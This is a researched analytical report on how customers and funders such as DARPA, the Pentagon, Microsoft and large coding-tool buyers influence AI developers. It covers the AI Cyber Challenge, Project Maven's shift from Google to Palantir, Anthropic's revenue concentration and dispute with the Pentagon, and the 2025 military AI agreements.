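By the time of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, private companies were spending far more on AI than the agency. Teams competed to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs and awarded points for finding and fixing them quickly and accurately.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams took part in the semifinal in August 2024 and seven advanced to the final. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million and required finalists to release their systems as open source. Trail of Bits, a small security company, received $2 million of the prize money to improve its entry before the final, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*.

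The systems improved a great deal in a year. In the semifinal they found 22 of the planted flaws, or 37 percent, and repaired 15. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final they found 54 of 63 and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted, compared with one the year before. The results aren't strictly comparable because the final used different programs, and the language models available to the teams had also improved between the two rounds. A successful task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

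Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical advice and donated $350,000 each in credits for their models, which came to $150,000 for each finalist. These frontier developers were donors, so DARPA was not really their customer. The amounts were tiny for companies of this size. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all seven teams together spent $82,000 on language models in the final round, for 1.9 million queries, or about 4 cents a query.

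The evidence suggests that the challenge mostly followed the developers' own work on cybersecurity rather than changing it. The teams combined general-purpose models that the developers were already selling with older tools for analyzing programs, and the program manager, Andrew Carney, singled out this combination as the real novelty. In its accounts of the contest, DARPA describes what the developers gave but mentions no research that any of them started or redirected because of it. A developer might still have learned from watching seven expert teams push its models hard, or used the published challenges to test later models. Establishing this would require the developers' internal plans from before and after the contest.

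The contest probably mattered more to the competitors. For a company like Trail of Bits, $2 million is a large sum, as the Air Force's $50,000 awards were for very small firms. DARPA and its partner, the government's health research agency, added $1.4 million in prizes. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) explains that teams get this money only if they show that they have put their technology to use in critical infrastructure. With this condition, DARPA was again trying to find a lasting customer for the technology it funded.

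### What military grant calls ask for

The Pentagon influences university researchers mostly through calls for grant proposals, which describe the research an agency hopes to fund. These calls are less visible than a race or a contest. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls issued between 2007 and 2023, used software to sort and search them, and read a selection closely.

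"Basic Research, Lethal Effects: Military AI Research Funding as Enlistment" describes the relationship between funders and researchers as "mutual enlistment", in which the Pentagon draws researchers toward military problems and researchers' enthusiasms shape what the Pentagon asks for. One fellowship invites "blue sky" research with no application in mind but requires that the work relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for research on laser sensing suggests that the results could help aim artillery. Researchers who want the money learn to describe their work as useful to the military, while the label "basic research" lets them feel that they have nothing to do with weapons.

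Academic research influenced the funding calls just as visibly. The calls focused heavily on control theory in the late 2000s, network science from about 2012, and finally AI. Particular techniques appeared in them shortly after becoming popular in universities. In one series on social science, a 2013 call about "belief formation" later became a call about "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm that was fashionable at the time. Widder and colleagues also describe a habit of praising a method and then justifying more funding for it by naming one remaining problem, usually that it doesn't work in realistic conditions.

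Many researchers would say that their work was general and would have been done anyway, whatever they wrote in the proposal. The funding calls give this view some support. In 2017 and 2018, when deep learning had taken over much of academic and commercial AI, calls in the series that Widder and colleagues followed cited its "crippling fragility", and several prohibited it. If the Pentagon had been setting the field's direction, deep learning should have suffered. Speech research survived DARPA's cuts in the 1970s, which also supports the researchers' view.

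The reply is weaker for institutions that rely on Pentagon money, such as Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. Even if each project there would have interested somebody, another funder might not have paid for all of them, or for the students who trained on them. General work can also serve a buyer's purpose very well, as Kahn believed when he resisted Cooper's applications. A call for proposals shows only what an agency hoped for. Widder and colleagues did not examine which proposals won or what the winners then did, so their study is better evidence of how funding calls are worded than of how the funding affects research.

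### Failures and the historical record

Histories are good at showing how events happened and in what order. Roland and Shiman established that Cooper added the applications to win over Congress, and that DARPA went ahead with the land vehicle without the Army's support, neither of which a regression on patent data would have revealed. They dismiss as futile the question of whether the program would have happened under other circumstances. What AI would look like without DARPA is harder still to determine. Historians can at best look for near-substitutes, such as Dickmanns's car or Aha's datasets, and these suggest that DARPA more often changed the timing of a development than made it possible.

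Judgments of DARPA's influence also depend on which programs people remember. Roland and Shiman mention a failure rate of perhaps 85 percent for DARPA's attempts. Suppose the agency backs 100 ideas and 15 succeed, but 10 of those would have succeeded with other funding. DARPA made the difference in only five cases, yet a list of its successes would include all 15 and leave out the 85 failures and whatever their researchers might have done instead. Forgetting can also make DARPA look less important than it was. Anyone who stopped following the land vehicle when DARPA dropped it would have missed what Carnegie Mellon did with the same problem 20 years later.

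DARPA's directors don't mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's successes for Congress. The agency commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the program's history, but a later head of the computing office decided to cancel the contract. He reasoned that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. The two historians never got full access to the agency's files, and they found more and better documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements.

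## Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Unlike many of DARPA's programs, Project Maven had a customer who wanted the product right away. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created a small team to help military analysts get through an enormous volume of drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). He set out the task in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). People would label objects in the footage, and algorithms trained on those labels would detect and classify objects in new video and alert an analyst. The team also had to find computing power and fit the software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

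The Project Maven team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and within its first year the military was using its technology against ISIS.

### Google's contract

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, which held the contract with the Pentagon. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a member of Google's defense sales team who put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million for Google over 18 months. The Pentagon had agreed not to mention Google without the company's approval.

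This was little money for Google, but its sales team expected spending on the program to reach $250 million a year. The team also thought the program was directly related to a coming Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was speeding up Google's cloud security certification, which the same employee called "priceless". So Google was planning around this buyer mostly for later orders and access, much like the federal contractors that Belenzon and Cioaca studied.

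The military also influenced the product. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would start testing its software the following June. Google's engineers kept adjusting the software, including its user interface, with the military. They planned to start with detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking certain kinds of objects, but were already considering harder problems the analysts had raised. At least 50 people at Google worked on the project, since that many met its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, that October. It is unclear whether any of them gave up other research to work on it.

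### The protest and the 2018 principles

The contract became public in March 2018. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, had warned colleagues months earlier that journalists might accuse the company of secretly building AI weapons. Diane Greene, who ran the division, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, well below the figure in the emails.

More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1 Greene announced that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report relayed in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She added that Google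 had taken the work when it was pursuing military contracts more aggressively. The staff had in effect made the contract not worth keeping, which would not be expected if researchers simply went wherever the pay was best.

Google then published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

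The pledge was narrower than the protesters' demand that Google stay out of "warfare technology". It didn't clearly rule out Maven, because software that labels objects in video is not a weapon, although it can help someone aim one. The pledge also covered only what Google would design or deploy, so general computer vision research could continue.

### From Google to Palantir

Google helped the Pentagon replace it on Project Maven. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Walker did not name the new supplier, which Google's internal ethics review had approved.

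Much of the program never changed contractors. ECS, the contractor Google worked under, calls itself Maven's prime integrator "since inception" in its marketing material and says it has fielded hundreds of algorithms. These process satellite radar and public online information as well as drone video. According to techyes's summary of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), Palantir ended up building the system, using technology from Microsoft, Amazon and others.

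Palantir's product, the Maven Smart System, does much more than label video. It combines satellite images, location data and other sources on one map and automatically detects potential targets, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). Palantir had tested a prototype with a limited number of operators by May 2024, when the Army awarded it $480 million to extend the system to thousands of users at five commands. Four months later, Palantir received a separate contract for access across all the military branches, worth $99.8 million according to GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024).

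| Date | Contract value | Users |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | $25–30 million in total, $15 million of it for Google | Testing of Google's software due to start in June 2018 |
| May 2024 | $480 million ceiling over five years | A limited number, with thousands planned |
| May 2025 | Ceiling raised by $795 million, to $1.275 billion | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | No change reported | About 50,000 |
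| September 2026 | No change reported | More than 100,000 |

*‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (DefenseScoop, 2025) gives the 2025 figures, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official for the 2026 figures. The user counts come from different officials, who may have defined a user differently, but growth this large is hard to explain by definitions alone. The contract ceilings are a worse guide to growth because they only limit what the Pentagon may order. The Pentagon had committed about $329 million by mid-2026, roughly a quarter of the ceiling, according to HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts.

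By May 2025 NATO had also signed a deal for its own version of Maven, to be used by the command that runs its operations. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), this secures its long-term use across the US military. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton, in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), that Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems.

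Maven now also uses large language models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Maven's users have tried OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which replaced Claude after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Google drops the pledge

Google was still working for the Pentagon. In 2020 it won a seven-figure contract to identify cyber threats (Syed, 2020, *Google Cloud secures seven-figure deal with U.S. Department of Defense*). Google's principles allowed this kind of military work.

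In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. *Responsible AI*, a post by the Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, justified the change by saying that billions of people now used AI as a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. Manyika and Hassabis also cited global competition. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks.

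The post did not mention that Google had removed the list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) established the removal in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. The stated reasons explain why a company might want more flexibility, but not why a ban on weapons in particular had become a mistake. Google could have kept the ban and still followed the new international frameworks.

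Five months later Google won a Pentagon AI contract with a $200 million ceiling (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). There is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked Google to remove the pledge. It may not have needed to ask, because a company that hopes to sell more to defense departments has a reason to drop such a pledge before anyone demands it.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Close to 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff had less influence than in 2018, partly because layoffs had weakened their position and Google could point to competitors that had accepted similar terms. One former employee, who had resigned over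 Maven, said that Google had also shut down the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize.

Google still showed some restraint after its pledge ended. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had advanced. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

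### Did Google's refusal matter?

Project Maven can be read as evidence that refusing only moves the work to another supplier, or that Google's refusal delayed the work and set a norm for several years. Which reading is right depends on whether the question is about the military's capability, the choice of supplier, or Google's own conduct.

The protests did not stop the military from getting AI for targeting. It was using Maven's algorithms before Google's software was due to reach its testers, and the Pentagon gave the program another $100 million a month after the news broke. In 2026, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, according to the Pentagon's AI chief.

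Google's withdrawal may have delayed Project Maven. When a supplier leaves, the buyer loses the difference between that supplier and the next best, plus the time it takes to switch. Both losses were probably small here. Google's sales team had called the contract a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", and Amazon was among the competitors. Maven's industry day in October 2017 drew more than 300 people from companies and universities, according to Science and Technology News (2017), though many of them presumably could not have done Google's job. Google also gave nine months' notice. If its successor needed a year to match its software, the military would have waited about three months.

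Palantir's schedule is a poor guide to how long Google would have taken to finish a video detector, because Palantir was building a far broader product. The best argument for a longer delay is that Palantir's system was still a prototype in 2024, seven years after Work's memo. But military software often takes years to move beyond a prototype, and the Pentagon split the program among several offices in 2022.

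The refusal had a clearer effect on who did the work. Somebody else took over Google's part, and the program came to depend on Palantir, which had no apparent reluctance. Palantir's head of defense growth told Albon that the company wanted to be able to integrate any new sensor or AI capability that came online. Competition also seems to have declined. The Army solicited one bid for the 2024 contract and received one. That is hard to attribute to Google's exit, because the Pentagon often gives production work to whoever built the prototype. Even if Google had stayed, it might have supplied the image recognition while Palantir built the platform around it.

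The evidence for a norm is strongest at Google, where the pledge lasted six years and eight months. Nolan writes that the Maven episode made the company wary of any project for the defense industry. The evidence for an industry-wide norm is much weaker, since Microsoft and Amazon technology went into Maven. There is also little sign that Google's research agenda changed. The pledge governed applications, and a better method for recognizing objects in photographs would also help anyone who applied it to drone video.

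On current evidence, the replacement reading is mostly right about Maven and the norm reading about Google. A refusal like this one should matter more when few other companies can do the work. Google seems to have recognized this in 2018, since its principles listed whether a technology was "unique or more generally available" as a factor it would weigh.

The refusal may also have made the program more secretive. Lawfare's review of Manson's book notes that Maven has been exempt from public-records requests since soon after the controversy. The exemption could be a reaction to the protest, or it could reflect the program's move into active targeting.

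Better records could settle much of this. The most useful would be accuracy scores for Maven's object detectors from 2018 to 2020, measured on the same footage. If accuracy kept rising through the handover in March 2019, Google's exit set the military back very little. A long plateau that similar Pentagon projects didn't have would suggest that the exit caused a delay. The Pentagon's rankings of the 2017 bids would show how far Google was ahead of the runner-up.

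To test for a norm, researchers would need Google's internal reviews from 2018 to 2025. These should list the military projects Google declined, and researchers could then check whether another company delivered each one at a similar time and price. If the norm influenced other companies, some of those projects should have been delivered late or not at all, and the companies' records should show that they turned down similar work with Google's example in mind.

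Little of this is likely to become public soon. Poulson found in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the government had deleted the public records of about $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS. A defense official justified the deletions by citing national security exceptions in the federal procurement rules.

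## What company accounts show about who pays AI developers

Contract records can show what the Pentagon pays a supplier, but judging how much that money matters to the supplier requires its own accounts. The best public figures for a frontier developer come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and an amended version with results through September.

### Anthropic's largest customers

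Two customers that Anthropic did not name each provided 12 percent of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10 percent, and the five largest together provided about 25 percent, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives the same figure for the top five. Revenue for those nine months was $33.242 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026), so the top five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each.

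Concentration also seems to be falling during 2026. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the share held by customers outside the top five at 79 percent in the third quarter. If the top five were the same companies all year, their share fell from about 29 percent in the first half to 21 percent.

A customer can come to account for a smaller share of a developer's revenue without spending less. Twelve percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $550 million. A customer just under the 10 percent threshold in 2026 would be paying about $4.4 billion a year, eight times as much.

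These percentages don't measure Anthropic's dependence on the cloud providers that resell Claude. About 48 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At least one of the three must have handled more than 10 percent, so Anthropic is evidently counting the companies that use Claude as its customers, not the resellers. Fried notes that the same three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it. Anthropic could lose more if a cloud provider stopped selling Claude than if any single customer left, although many users would presumably find another way to buy it.

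### The Pentagon's share

The Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic is capped at $200 million, or at most $100 million a year on average. The table compares that with Anthropic's revenue, using Sacra's figures for 2025 and for individual quarters.

| Period | Revenue at a yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $18.9 billion | 0.5% |
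| First nine months of 2026 | $44.3 billion | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $67.8 billion | 0.1% |

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, so the first-quarter row is the most relevant to the dispute. By then the agreement was worth at most about half a percent of Anthropic's sales.

The ceiling is also only the most the Pentagon could have spent. If it had used only a quarter of that, as with Palantir's Maven contract, it would have paid about $25 million a year. The average top-five customer would pay even the full $100 million in 16 or 17 days. The Pentagon would still have been a substantial account, since Fried reports that only about 250 customers pay Anthropic $10 million or more a year.

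The Pentagon also had access to Claude outside the agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department used Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and that defense contractors sold the government products containing Claude. Anthropic's executives gave higher figures in the court case over the supply-chain designation. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the head of the company's public-sector business expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately.

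Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated the company's losses under two readings of the government's actions. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of his declaration. On the narrow reading, customers could not use Claude in work for the Pentagon, which put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. On the broad reading, companies would fear losing their own government contracts if they dealt with Anthropic at all. Rao thought this could eliminate 50 to 100 percent of Anthropic's revenue from defense contractors and others that depended on the Pentagon. The company-wide estimate of several billion dollars allowed for how likely each customer was to take the broad reading.

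So most of the threatened loss would have come from other buyers. A direct loss of $500 million would be about 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

Investors may have been a bigger worry for Anthropic than customers. Rao said the company had earned more than $5 billion since it began selling its models, but had raised more than $60 billion from outside investors. One major investor told Rao that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

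Little of this damage is visible in Anthropic's total revenue. Quartz reported that the company's annualized revenue grew from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in the months after the standoff began, and that paid consumer subscriptions more than doubled. The dispute may have attracted some customers. But Anthropic was growing so fast that its total revenue could have hidden a loss of several billion dollars, and the injunction limited what the government could do. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still warned in its prospectus that customers might delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute.

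In March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the Pentagon with models at nominal cost while it moved to other suppliers. If the Pentagon had influence over Anthropic, its payments seem unlikely to have been the main source of it.

### Palantir's dependence on government

Palantir, by contrast, received about 41 percent of its 2025 revenue from the U.S. government, or $1.86 billion out of $4.48 billion, according to its results. A customer with the same share of Anthropic's revenue would be paying it about $18 billion a year. Palantir's U.S. commercial sales more than doubled in 2025, but its U.S. government sales also grew by more than half, so the government's share hardly changed.

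Maven accounts for only a small part of this. The Pentagon's commitments to Maven up to mid-2026, averaged over about two years, equal less than 4 percent of Palantir's 2025 revenue per year. Palantir would lose much more if it fell out with the government as a whole.

Palantir developed its early software for intelligence analysts, so it chose this customer from the start, and dependence may not have been what made it willing to do military work. Dependent suppliers also sometimes challenge their customers. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for planning a new intelligence system without properly considering commercial products, and won. But it was suing for the chance to sell the Army more, which is much easier for a defense supplier than refusing a use that the Army wants.

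### Coding products as anchor customers

Anthropic's clearest anchor customers in 2025 were probably Cursor, a code editor, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft. VentureBeat reported that August that the two accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion revenue run rate. A run rate projects a recent month's revenue over a full year, so Anthropic had not yet received $1.2 billion from them. The two 12 percent customers in the prospectus paid about $1.1 billion between them in 2025. They may well be the same two, but *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) points out that this is a guess by investors.

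The order of events suggests that these customers first came to Anthropic because Claude was already good at coding, although customers of this size could plausibly have pushed Anthropic in that direction. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and promoted it partly on its coding ability. GitHub added the model to Copilot later that year. GitHub's parent company was OpenAI's largest backer, so GitHub had little reason to offer a competitor's model unless programmers wanted it.

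Anthropic's next moves are harder to interpret. It launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and by August the tool had a run rate of nearly $400 million, a third of what Cursor and Copilot together were bringing in. Anthropic also added automated security reviews for code written by AI. The market-size effect predicts such moves when a developer finds that programmers will pay. In a survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic had 42 percent of the market for code generation, twice OpenAI's share.

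Anthropic had other reasons to work on coding, though. VentureBeat's source said that the rest of Anthropic's business had grown more than elevenfold in a year, so demand went well beyond two buyers. Programs are also easy to test automatically, which helps developers train a model and measure its progress. Anthropic uses its models internally too. Nolan reports that it told investors they "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. A company that hopes to speed up its research with AI would want a model that can program even if nobody else paid for one.

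The 2026 figures show that neither of the two large customers, whoever they were, now provides more than 10 percent of revenue, yet Anthropic still focuses on coding. Sacra describes Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model as meant for complex coding and professional work. This is only a rough test, but it seems unlikely that Cursor and Copilot created Anthropic's focus on coding, although they may have strengthened it.

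### How buyers leave or become rivals

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave easily. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based fees, and many contracts let customers cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than three months' sales at the third-quarter rate.

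Anthropic cannot cut its own costs nearly as easily. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade and could not get out of about 80 percent of it. The total has since grown. By Sacra's figures, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep its heaviest users satisfied, even when no single one is indispensable.

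The company is trying to reduce the risk by offering lower rates to customers that commit to minimum spending over several years. New model prices and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of that drop probably reflects large customers' bargaining power, but competition would have pushed prices down anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Claude Opus 4 cost roughly seven times as much for certain tasks.

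A customer can leave a developer gradually. Cursor offers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI alongside Claude, and GitHub Copilot also lets users choose among developers. If Claude falls behind, users of either product can switch models without Cursor or GitHub canceling anything.

A customer can also start making its own model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets others download and modify. By then, Anthropic had been competing with Cursor through Claude Code for some time. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes legal software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. A developer that enters a successful customer's market gains direct access to users but risks losing the customer.

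### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had a larger role at OpenAI than Cursor or GitHub had at Anthropic, but it was an investor and cloud provider as well as a customer. In 2019 it invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and to make Microsoft its preferred partner for commercial products. The following year Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's training runs and took an exclusive license to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Microsoft's investment had reached $13 billion by August 2025.

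GitHub Copilot was the first major product of this partnership. GitHub previewed it in 2021, using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public GitHub code. As with Claude, some of the coding ability came before the large customer. OpenAI's researchers wrote that year that GPT-3 could already produce simple programs without being specifically trained to do so, and that this had encouraged them to go further.

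Microsoft probably had more influence on the scale of OpenAI's research than on which capabilities it built. In 2019, OpenAI could not have bought the computing power for very large models with its own sales revenue. But Microsoft provided that computing power as an investor and supplier, so the case is weak evidence of how much a customer can influence a developer just by buying its products.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is no longer exclusive. Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report and now sells Anthropic's Claude through its cloud. Anthropic has in turn committed to spend $31.4 billion with Microsoft, according to Dina.

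### What it costs to enforce the rules

Developers also earn money from customers who break their rules. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it had identified as violating its usage policy or commercial terms. Together, these customers paid Anthropic at least as much as its average top-five customer did. At an annual rate, they paid 22 to 31 times the maximum average yearly value of the Pentagon agreement.

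EconoTimes stresses that the figure isn't a forecast of lost revenue. Anthropic said that stricter enforcement might slow its growth, but not when or by how much. Some of these customers might start following the rules and keep paying. Whenever demand exceeds capacity, Anthropic could also recover part of the loss by selling the computing power the others had used to someone else. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't caught.

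Some outside experts believe that much of this amount comes from distillation, in which a customer queries a model a huge number of times and trains another model on the answers. The whole amount therefore shouldn't be counted as the cost of preventing dangerous misuse. Stopping distillation protects Anthropic from competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to do it even if it loses some sales. It has less commercial reason to ban a customer who pays well and harms only third parties.

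Counts of banned accounts don't help much to distinguish these cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, but a free account and a company spending $10 million a year each count as one ban. A breakdown of the revenue lost to bans by type of violation would show much more clearly what Anthropic gives up to prevent misuse.

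## The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon provided well under 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue when the two fell out in early 2026. Their dispute is therefore a good test of whether a customer that provides little of a developer's revenue can steer it by means other than spending. The dispute grew out of arrangements that several developers had made with the military in 2024.

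### The 2024 partnerships

OpenAI and Meta each changed their own rules before starting military work. OpenAI prohibited military uses of its technology until 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). That December, OpenAI and Anduril announced that they would work together on defenses against drones. Meta's rules for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, also excluded military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

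Anthropic reached the military through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In the same month as Meta's change, the three announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon servers approved for secret data. According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024.

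Anduril offered OpenAI records of drone threats that could be used to train models, much as Chinese police departments had footage that could be used for training. Palantir and Amazon offered access to secure networks. Meta gave its models away, so it stood to gain wider adoption but no direct payment. There is no public evidence that any of the three developers redirected its research as a result.

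The effect on terms of use is easier to see, although the policy changes came before the deals. OpenAI relaxed its policy almost eleven months before the Anduril partnership, and Google later dropped its weapons pledge before winning a large Pentagon contract. The companies may have changed their rules in the hope of winning military customers, before any particular customer asked.

Selling through a partner also affects who can enforce those rules. Tillipman notes that when another company builds a model into its own platform, the developer's agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model. Anthropic was in this position with Maven, which ran Claude on classified networks under Palantir's contract.

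### What the July 2025 agreements contain

In July 2025 the Pentagon contracted directly with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's was an "other transaction", a type of agreement outside the main federal procurement rules. The parties negotiate their own safeguards and way of settling disputes, so they have few default rules to fall back on if they disagree.

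The public knew little about the contracts' terms until September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The table matches the main terms to the ways a buyer can influence a developer.

| Term | Means of influence | Evidence about research |
|---|---|---|
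| Prototypes of military tools | Money and the promise of later orders | The companies developed tools, but no new line of research is documented |
| Briefings to the companies on missions, threats and future plans for AI | Access to data, and the promise of later orders | The stated purpose includes informing development, but no resulting project is documented |
| Test datasets for military uses | Tests and benchmarks | The companies may receive them, but no change in training is documented |
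| "Iterative refinement" of frontier models | Written specifications | The Pentagon hoped for it, but no resulting change in a model or in research is documented |
| OpenAI engineers placed with military units | Access to users and secure networks | The engineers help staff install and use the system, and no effect on research is documented |

The prototypes were supposed to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in uses ranging from combat to logistics. They became the basis for tools that the Pentagon later put on its classified networks. The first contract was therefore valuable partly because of the work that might follow, as in Belenzon and Cioaca's data on federal contractors. Later versions of the contract added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

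Under the information-sharing terms, the Pentagon could brief the companies on its operations, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. A developer that knows what a buyer will want in two years can start building it before the buyer places an order. The companies in turn agreed to brief the Pentagon on model performance and likely future uses, and to comment on its AI strategy. This gave the suppliers some influence over what their customer would ask for next. Widder and colleagues found a similar exchange in the Pentagon's calls for university research, which often included techniques that academics had recently made popular.

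The test datasets could influence research at little cost to the Pentagon. A developer whose model scores 60 percent on a set of intelligence reports when a competitor's scores 80 has a reason to find out why, whatever the contract pays. DARPA's speech tests had this effect on a whole field, but they let many laboratories compare scores. The Pentagon's datasets were for four companies, and it is not publicly known whether the Pentagon ranked them.

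All four agreements express the hope that exchanging information will allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This phrase comes closest to describing a change in the technology itself. It could mean adjusting a separate copy for the military, as Anthropic had already done with Claude Gov, or changing how the developer trains its main model.

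OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the commands that run operations. The Battle Management developers at Pearl Harbor had a similar arrangement in the 1980s, and naval officers' complaints led directly to changes in the software. OpenAI's engineers may likewise report problems that the company then decides to solve, though nothing released so far establishes that they have.

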